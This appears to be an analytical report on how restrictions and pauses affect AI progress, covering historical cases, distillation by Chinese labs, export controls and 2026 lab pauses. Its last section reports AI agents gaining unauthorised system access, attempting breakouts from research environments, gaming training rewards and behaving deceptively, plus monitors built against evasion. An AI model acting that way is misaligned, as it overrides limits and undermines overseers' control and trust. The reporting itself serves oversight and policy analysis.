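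*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the funding rule's effect by counting later papers that cited the field's founding work. It compared changes in how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields at about the same time, and the two had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001, but the funding rule applied only to stem cells. If the American share of citations had fallen in both fields, something other than the rule would probably have been responsible.

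American stem-cell output fell to about half of its expected level in 2001 and to about 41 percent in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall then shrank to an average of 29 percent between 2004 and 2007. Furman and colleagues found no detectable difference from foreign output by 2007.

The recovery took place while the restriction was still in force, since the government didn't reverse the policy until 2009. Overhang can't explain it, because nothing had ended. Scientists had instead found ways around the rule:

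- Private money: Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions did not.
- Foreign partners: papers that Americans wrote with scientists abroad declined only in 2001, while purely American papers fell further.

State governments also promised money, but very little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

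American output returned to its expected level but didn't rise above it to make up for the lost work. The annual shortfalls between 2001 and 2007 add up to nearly three years' worth of American output. American research therefore seems to have resumed at its old rate, although foreign scientists may have made some of the missing discoveries.

The result depends on the comparison group. Using papers published in the same journals alongside the founding work gives similar results, but when Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem-cell research, they found a significant decline only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds of research, so the policy probably affected both. If many did switch, they moved their effort to a neighbouring field without reducing it. Uncertainty may also have contributed to the decline,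 since the 2000 presidential election had already left scientists unsure whether federal funding would arrive.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, a rare case of a government suddenly taking an AI tool away. The authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. Economists used the block to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT, by comparing the activity of programmers in Italy and neighbouring countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

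The first results came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to release a new version of their software, and then they recovered. Of the four measures studied, only releases fell significantly, and programmers without a listed organisation showed no significant drop. Italians also increased their use of tools for getting around internet blocks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that setting up these tools had probably taken time away from programming.

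Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this version with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at the first four working days. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although their routine work, such as fixing bugs, fell slightly. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky now describe the evidence of evasion as tentative.

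The reversal may reflect how unreliable ChatGPT was at the time. In one test the study cites, it answered 52 percent of programming questions incorrectly, and people overlooked these errors 39 percent of the time, so losing it might well have helped beginners. Programmers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology, and other chatbots.

The Italian result may understate the harm from a waiting period, which would similarly leave researchers with an older model, because the AI tools of 2026 do far more of the work. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas the estimated effect of ChatGPT on programmers in 2023 was so small that it changed sign between two versions of the same study. A company's staff also couldn't get around an internal waiting period by disguising their country. Four working days are too short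 to show how teams would reorganise around a lasting restriction.

### Rules that stay in place

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and has no end date. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, it estimated that app use would be about a third lower in the long run.

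The study mostly compares the app store before and after the law, so its evidence is weaker than a comparison with apps that the law didn't affect. But it identifies a loss that a later recovery wouldn't easily repair. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer of them try, some of the apps that never get made would have become popular.

French labour law offers a sharper comparison because many of its rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies with patents drops sharply just below this threshold. Companies just below it also increase their inventing less when demand grows, presumably because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by roughly 5 percent for as long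 as they apply, with the loss concentrated in minor improvements rather than radical inventions.

Both restrictions placed a continuing burden on work instead of halting it for a set period. Neither case is evidence of whether progress catches up after a restriction ends, because the rules remained in force, but both illustrate how a modest requirement can slow innovation for years. The closest equivalents in AI are permanent requirements such as evaluations before release.

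### What carries over to frontier AI

A company might avoid Amodei's proposed waiting period by improving its models in small steps, much as French companies stay below 50 employees to avoid the rules that apply above that threshold. The size of the French effect can't be used to estimate the size of this one, because it depends on how many companies are near the threshold and how much the rules cost them.

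The GDPR figures transfer even less well, because they come from a market that thousands of small developers could enter cheaply, whereas only a few companies can afford to build frontier models. A new rule is unlikely to drive out a third of these companies. An average effect is also a poor guide with so few companies, because one or two of them could determine how much the frontier slows. Evasion should be harder too, since regulators could monitor a handful of large companies more easily than thousands of developers.

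The stem-cell case shows that well-funded researchers can get around a restriction within a few years, but the sums involved were tiny by the standards of AI. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005, so a few donors could replace a large part of it. No donor could replace a frontier company's data centres. The stem-cell restriction also applied only to federal money, while a legal limit on AI training would apply to private money too. Researchers could in principle move their work abroad, but they would need large numbers of advanced chips there, and US export controls limit where such chips can go.

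The biggest difference between the historical cases and AI is how fast the inputs grow. No input in the historical cases grew nearly as fast as the fivefold a year in the worked example. Heninger's negative result therefore probably underestimates how much an AI company could catch up after a short pause, as long as it could still pay for chips.

That condition becomes harder to meet as a restriction gets longer. The fivefold growth comes largely from companies spending more on chips and only partly from better chips. Heninger's review starts from a hypothetical five-year ban on all AI progress everywhere. At fivefold growth a year, companies would have more than 3,000 times as much compute by the end (5^5 = 3,125), but they would have little reason to buy that many chips if they couldn't use them to build better models.

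## Diffusion to rivals under export controls, distillation and delayed releases

Restricting the leading AI companies affects their lead over rivals as well as their own progress. In the United States, a common objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and overtake American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has said that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". This objection assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. ChinaTalk argues that much of it does, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

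### How followers learn from a leader

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is most useful for skills that the stronger model gained through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A developer that is behind can train on the successful solutions without running the failed attempts. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

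In one experiment, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model. But distillation still requires chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the result depends on how many answers the copier can collect and how much compute it has for training.

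Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, but ChinaTalk says sellers often offer them to others for far less a few months later.

Knowing that a method works saves effort too, because researchers don't have to try all the alternatives. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Ideas also spread when researchers publish papers, change jobs or talk at parties, and spies may steal methods or the models themselves.

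Ideas also flow from China to the United States. American companies read Chinese papers and can apply what they learn using many more chips than Chinese companies have. Followers also still have to do their own research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

### The size of the gap

Epoch found that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap could now be growing. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate of up to nine months, citing tighter rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation.

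Such figures normally measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government considering a pause needs the forward-looking figure, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and help from AI.

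Epoch measures a separate lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. An earlier edition put the lag at three months and 7 points. Many leading open models are Chinese, but the lag does not measure China's position, because Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed and American companies have released open ones. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would correspond to nearly seven months (arithmetic), which is longer than the four months Epoch reports.

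By restricting access to its own model, a company can keep a dangerous ability out of general use only until open-weight models catch up. In cybersecurity, that lag has shortened. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

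### The Institute for Progress estimate

To predict how a restriction would change the US lead, forecasters need to know how far behind Chinese companies would be if they couldn't copy. ChinaTalk relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), based on the leading US companies having about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and capabilities, IFP infers that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its reasoning model, R1, it estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch observes.

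A factor of 16 is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of compute corresponds to 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute, which matches 80,000 Hours' description of distillation as equivalent to having four times as many chips.

The estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio, and other measures give very different values. In October 2025, IFP itself put the US advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at fivefold. A Federal Reserve analysis from the same month, cited by Just Security, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. For chips produced in 2026 alone, IFP estimated a US advantage of 21- to 49-fold if China received no exported or smuggled chips.

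| Measure of the US advantage | Ratio | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputing capacity, 2025 | 5 | 7.5 months |
| Share of high-end AI compute, 2025 | 5.3 | 7.8 months |
| Compute of the leading companies | 16 | 13 months |
| Chips produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 | 14 to 18 months |

(Arithmetic, at 3.25 months per doubling.)

A fivefold compute advantage would account for the whole observed gap without any effect from distillation. The 16-fold figure is probably better here because it compares the companies that build frontier models, while national totals include chips used for other work.

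IFP's 13-month figure fits a Chinese follower that can't distil but still learns from papers and former employees of American companies. In the earlier worked example, where effective compute grows about 17-fold a year, a company that trains with a sixteenth of the leader's compute but has the same methods is about 12 months behind. If it were cut off from American ideas and had to discover its own methods with a sixteenth of the research compute, it would end up about 21 months behind (arithmetic).

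The evidence on distillation is thin. Epoch's review found that distilling R1 into smaller models saved several times the pretraining compute on one science benchmark and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics benchmark, but gains on a few benchmarks may not carry over to general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat its best competitors on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold compute across a broad set of abilities. IFP's factor of four is consistent with this, but so are other values. A factor of two would recover about three months, and a factor of six about eight months (our calculation).

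Some researchers think that distillation's role in Chinese AI progress is overstated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main reason for that progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points to original methods that Chinese companies have published. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert finds that the benefits vary widely and are largest where a company hasn't yet built its own training process for a skill.

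A decision by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides some evidence on the other side. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company wouldn't distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. He believed that distillation could bring the company close to the frontier but never past it. ByteDance can tolerate falling behind because it has other sources of revenue. This suggests that distillation matters even to a large company with talented researchers, although nobody has published an estimate of how many months the decision set it back.

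ChinaTalk suspects that copying in all its forms shortens the American lead by somewhat more than 6.5 months. This is hard to reconcile with its view that the real lead is about nine months once unreleased American models are included. If compute alone would produce a 13-month lead in what companies have built, copying has shortened it by only four months. Either the lead without copying would be longer than 13 months, which the calculation above supports, or copying shortens it by less than ChinaTalk believes.

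### Export controls and DeepSeek

Chip controls have restricted access to compute for years, so they offer some evidence on what such restrictions do. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Since December 2024, US rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips this year, according to 80,000 Hours.

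Chinese companies would buy fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Without that markup, the same spending would buy 1.6 times as much compute, which is worth about two months at IFP's rate (arithmetic). This probably underestimates the controls' effect, since cheaper chips might also lead the companies to spend more.

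Epoch found that the gap in training compute between the two countries had grown, though not dramatically. It guesses that the gap in total compute has barely changed, which would explain why the capability gap has stayed fairly constant. The growth equations also give a constant capability gap for a company with a constant fraction of its rival's compute.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. The release seemed to show that export controls had failed. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as its rough guess for OpenAI's o1. Many people concluded that the chip shortage had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

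Scarcity might help because each failure costs less when training runs are small, so a company with small runs can try unusual methods. A frontier company may keep to methods it knows will work. DeepSeek has published several original techniques that make models cheaper to train or run.

Epoch nevertheless expects companies with more compute to find more improvements. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and methods like the Transformer favour companies that can train large models. American companies can also use higher pay to attract staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

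DeepSeek's record fits Epoch's account better than the claim about scarcity. R1 came out after o1 had shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek could save effort by following a proven approach. Its efficiency shows how much a company can do with few chips, but not that DeepSeek would have discovered less with more chips. According to IFP, Chinese companies repeatedly name the chip shortage as their greatest bottleneck.

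Scarcity may have encouraged distillation more than invention. A former ByteDance researcher cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that shortages of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Anthropic's Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. If so, forecasts based on chip controls alone overstate how far China will fall behind, because companies partly replace the missing compute with the outputs of American models.

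### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also found ways to get American chips. 80,000 Hours reports that these will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Some purchases are legal. This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand. Their network moved, or tried to move, chips worth at least $160 million.

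Renting chips abroad is a larger channel. US rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but have allowed those companies to rent the same chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers to train a model. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

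Enforcement can reduce such evasion. Malaysia began to require export permits after the US threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. The US has since tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Zhipu's reported delay is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it suggests that the rented chips were hard to replace quickly.

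Anthropic claims that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both steps. At IFP's rate, ending distillation would restore a lead of 13 months, and a 49-fold compute advantage would give a lead of 18 months. By the same calculation, a 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold, or much slower progress in Chinese methods.

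### Distillation campaigns and defences

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese companies distilled their models in breach of the terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) described the most detailed of these reports, which Anthropic published in February. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million of them.

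Ordinary Chinese businesses and universities also use American models to produce training data, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Many of them want small, cheap models for particular jobs, so this use is only weak evidence about the frontier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to accusing all of China based on a report about three laboratories.

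Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, try to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back to the model. Anthropic also charges for requests its model refuses as suspected distillation. It says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent and might cost it about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

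Even a 99 percent cut may leave enough data to be useful. Epoch calculates that about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and it uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange with Claude. At that rate, the 180 million messages contained 1.8 trillion tokens. One percent of this is 18 billion, or an average of 3.6 billion for each of the five companies. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one, and models learn less from answers that don't include reasoning, so the cut should still reduce the benefit of distillation, but by less than 99 percent.

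Distillers can adapt in several ways. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved a lot when trained on these reconstructions.

Coding ability is especially hard to protect from distillation. When a model works on a programmer's computer, the programmer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can record these actions, check the code by running it and continue training with its own reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, concentrated on this kind of work. Coding also contributes more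 directly to automated AI R&D than any other skill, so copying it could speed up a follower's research the most.

### If the leader caps its compute

Suppose that US companies cap their research compute while Chinese companies keep theirs, and that both previously devoted the same share of their compute to research. At IFP's rate, each halving of US research compute removes 3.25 months from the lead that compute provides. The effect on the actual lead depends on how much distillation helps the follower as the gap narrows. Distillation might continue to close half of the gap, or it might remain worth four times the compute until the follower catches up.

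| US research compute after the cap | US compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation closes half | Lead if distillation is worth four times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

(Arithmetic from IFP's figures.)

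If distillation always closes half of the gap, US companies lose only a quarter of their lead when they give up half of their research compute. Each doubling of research compute raises capabilities by the same amount, and halving it removes one of the four doublings that make up the lead. Larsen and Dean's cap, which cuts research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's compute, would leave a lead of about three months.

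If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by a fixed factor, the same cap would remove the lead entirely. That is probably too pessimistic, because a follower learns little from a model that is barely better than its own. But for small cuts, the two assumptions give similar results. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of current safety proposals at perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that cost is a loss of compute, the lead would shrink by no more than about three days (our calculation).

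A cap also slows the search for better methods, an effect the table leaves out. This shrinks the lead further if the capped companies would have kept those methods secret, but hardly changes it if Chinese companies would soon have learned them anyway, because then both sides lose them.

The figures in the table assume that American research compute under the cap keeps growing as fast as Chinese compute. If the US instead froze its research compute at today's amount while Chinese compute grew fivefold a year, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in about 21 months (calculated from these figures).

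Nobody has settled how much of the lead the US could safely give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

### If the leader delays releases by six months

When companies delay releasing their models, rivals have older models to copy. Suppose US companies currently hold models back for two months, and Chinese models are seven months behind the best released American model and therefore nine months behind the best unreleased one. Suppose the US companies then extend the delay by six months, to eight months in total.

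| Progress that Chinese companies lose | Gap to the best released US model | Gap to the best unreleased US model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 7 months | 9 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| Three months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Six months | 7 months | 15 months |

(Arithmetic.)

If American companies delay their releases and Chinese companies don't depend on those releases at all, the Chinese companies nearly catch up with the American models on sale, but they stay nine months behind the best unreleased American model. If Chinese companies depend on American releases completely, they stay seven months behind the models on sale, and their gap to the best unreleased model grows to 15 months. ChinaTalk expects a delay to preserve the real US lead and perhaps widen it.

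On IFP's figures, Chinese companies are unlikely to lose the full six months. If they would be 13 months behind without any distillation, they could lose at most about four months. They could also still learn from papers, former employees and rumours about unreleased models. The loss would build up slowly, because they could keep learning from the models already on sale. Once the new wait was in place, American models would come out as often as before, only later, so the wait would delay Chinese companies without lastingly slowing their progress.

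The leader might also lose some speed, because it would have less revenue to spend on chips, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would necessarily win the lost sales. But US companies could use the unreleased models for their own research during the delay. Epoch thinks that AI help with research could widen the gap in the next few years even if the compute ratio stays the same.

All of this assumes that the leading US companies delay together. If only one does, Chinese companies can distil its competitors' models instead. DeepSeek may already have switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, according to an analysis of the words that models use unusually often, though Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give such evidence.

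## What AI companies did with compute and staff during the 2026 pauses

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training and some releases, without agreeing to slow down together. Several of these pauses came after AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems while companies or their partners were training or testing them. The pauses provide case reports rather than experimental evidence, because nobody knows how fast either company would have moved without them. Most of the details also come from the companies themselves.

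| Case | What stopped | How long | Where staff or compute went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April freeze | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Rebuilding and testing the environments |
| Anthropic's security drive, from April | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams | About 150 product engineers and some researchers moved to security and related work |
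| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Safety tests, smaller runs and other models |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Building a monitor for those environments |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests by teams of AI agents |
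| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Cancelled | The base model stays in use |

### Where OpenAI's compute went

OpenAI's summer pause began with a broader stoppage on 20 July, when the company shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The company announced the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

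OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the July shutdown sharply reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI continued some training of Astra, the model it was preparing for release, but until 6 August most of the compute for Astra went to testing safety and security improvements.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

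Based on these percentages, Astra-class models used about a quarter of the chips in the analysed work before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. The total fell by about 2 percent, but would have fallen by 15 percent if the chips taken from Astra had stood idle (arithmetic).

The contrast with July suggests that a restriction's effect depends on what alternatives it leaves. The July shutdown removed a shared service, so teams had few other places to run their jobs. The August restriction covered one class of models, and researchers switched to others within a week. A law that restricted only a company's newest model might have a similarly small effect on how much compute the company uses for research.

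The effect on progress could still be larger than 2 percent. Researchers had presumably chosen Astra because experiments on it were the most useful. If research depends on experiments close in size to the largest models, as Whitfill and Wu assume in one version of their analysis, the same chips contribute less to progress when they run older models. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning during one week, and the July shutdown had already lowered their baseline.

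OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links this rise to coding agents but notes that its compute had also grown. The count shows that the restrictions didn't stop researchers from working, but not that they learned as much, because it gives a small test the same weight as a large one.

The new safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors. If the same overhead applied to everything a company did, the company would need 20 percent more chips for the same work, which works out to about six weeks of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Even in this exaggerated case, monitoring would cause a single delay and no lasting slowdown, as long as the overhead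 stayed at 20 percent.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that companies might have paused for other reasons, either to cut spending before selling shares to the public or because they had run out of compute. The August figures count against cost-cutting, since OpenAI kept nearly all of the freed chips in use. They don't rule out a shortage, because researchers short of chips would also have used the freed ones at once.

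### The September pause and the cancelled release

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October.

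The pause was shorter than the summer one but affected more kinds of work. Without internal inference, staff couldn't use the company's best models for their own research, so the pause also worked like an 11-day waiting period. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller pause, in which the company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that tests had missed.

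During the September pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, also found weaknesses. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

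Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). The cancellation kept the model from customers and from rivals who could have distilled it. But the base model stays in use, so OpenAI can still build on the result of the most expensive stage of training. The cancellation therefore slows the public frontier more than OpenAI's research.

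### Anthropic's smaller interruptions

Anthropic interrupted its work several times before the summer incidents. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards, and restarted from a version saved before the problem appeared. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and fixed them before using them again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both episodes.

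Losing three days of a training run is almost purely a delay, because the company has to repeat the work. The effect of the April freeze is harder to judge. Developers couldn't add new environments for a month, but some of the repair work would also have made later models more capable, because a model that trains on broken tasks may learn the wrong things.

For several weeks in the summer, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models. It used the time to build a monitor for these environments, designed so that training wouldn't teach models to evade it. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated monitor.

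Outsiders learned about Anthropic's pause late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had slowed some of its model development after the incidents.

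Anthropic has also held back finished models. It kept Mythos from the public between February and June. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. More recently, Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and suspended public releases of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Holding a model back internally can slow research directly, as a waiting period can.

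Anthropic kept releasing other products. Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Judging by these releases, customers would have seen little sign of a slowdown that autumn.

### Whether the pauses show in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The available ECI scores show no slowdown after OpenAI's summer pause. Epoch estimated that the frontier grew by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and the start of September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so by that trend a new frontier model in September 2026 should have scored about 165. Astra scored 167, so growth over those 13 months was about 16 points a year. On these figures, Astra was about seven weeks ahead of the trend.

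This comparison can't show that the pause had no effect. OpenAI already had evidence of Astra's hacking abilities on 7 August, so much of the model's capability came from work done before or during the pause. One model is also too little data to estimate a growth rate for the months that followed.

Even with more scores, the effect would be too small to find. If a two-week pause delayed progress by its full length, it would leave the ECI about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been. By the same arithmetic, the 11-day pause would lower it by about 0.4 points, which is also how much Epoch's scores for OpenAI's o1 differ between two editions of its data. The real effects are probably smaller, since much of the company's research continued.

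The frontier score also changes only when a new model beats the old record. A company can hide a delay by shortening the last stages of training, or make one look longer by waiting for a better launch date. If another company holds the record, the pause may not affect the score. The index leaves out models that companies withhold.

If record-setting models typically land one point above or below the trend, researchers would need about 32 of them before the pause and 32 after it to distinguish a half-point drop from chance, using the usual standard of two standard errors. At one record a month, collecting these 64 models would take more than five years, and growth would surely change for other reasons in that time.

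METR's study of Anthropic, which didn't depend on release dates, found that the pace doubled over a period that included the company's summer pause. The pause therefore didn't cancel the acceleration, but METR was comparing one year with another and wasn't trying to measure the effect of a few weeks.

Weekly compute records are much more sensitive to a pause than any score for released models. OpenAI's data show the August restriction within a week, and they also show where the chips went. A regulator who wanted to know whether a company had paused would learn more from such records, although the records alone wouldn't show how much the pause had slowed progress.

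### Moving staff to safety work

Anthropic's security team started the company's largest documented staff move in early April, because it thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. News reports in September described the move alongside the July incidents, but it began before them and was not a response to them. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic.

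Moving product engineers mainly delays features customers would have paid for. It slows capability research only indirectly, if lower revenue leaves less money for chips. Moving researchers reduces research effort immediately, but the estimates of labour's importance imply that the loss is small. An elasticity of 0.15 to 0.24 implies that a company that moved a tenth of its research staff would lose 1.6 to 2.5 percent of its research effort, or more if it moved its best people.

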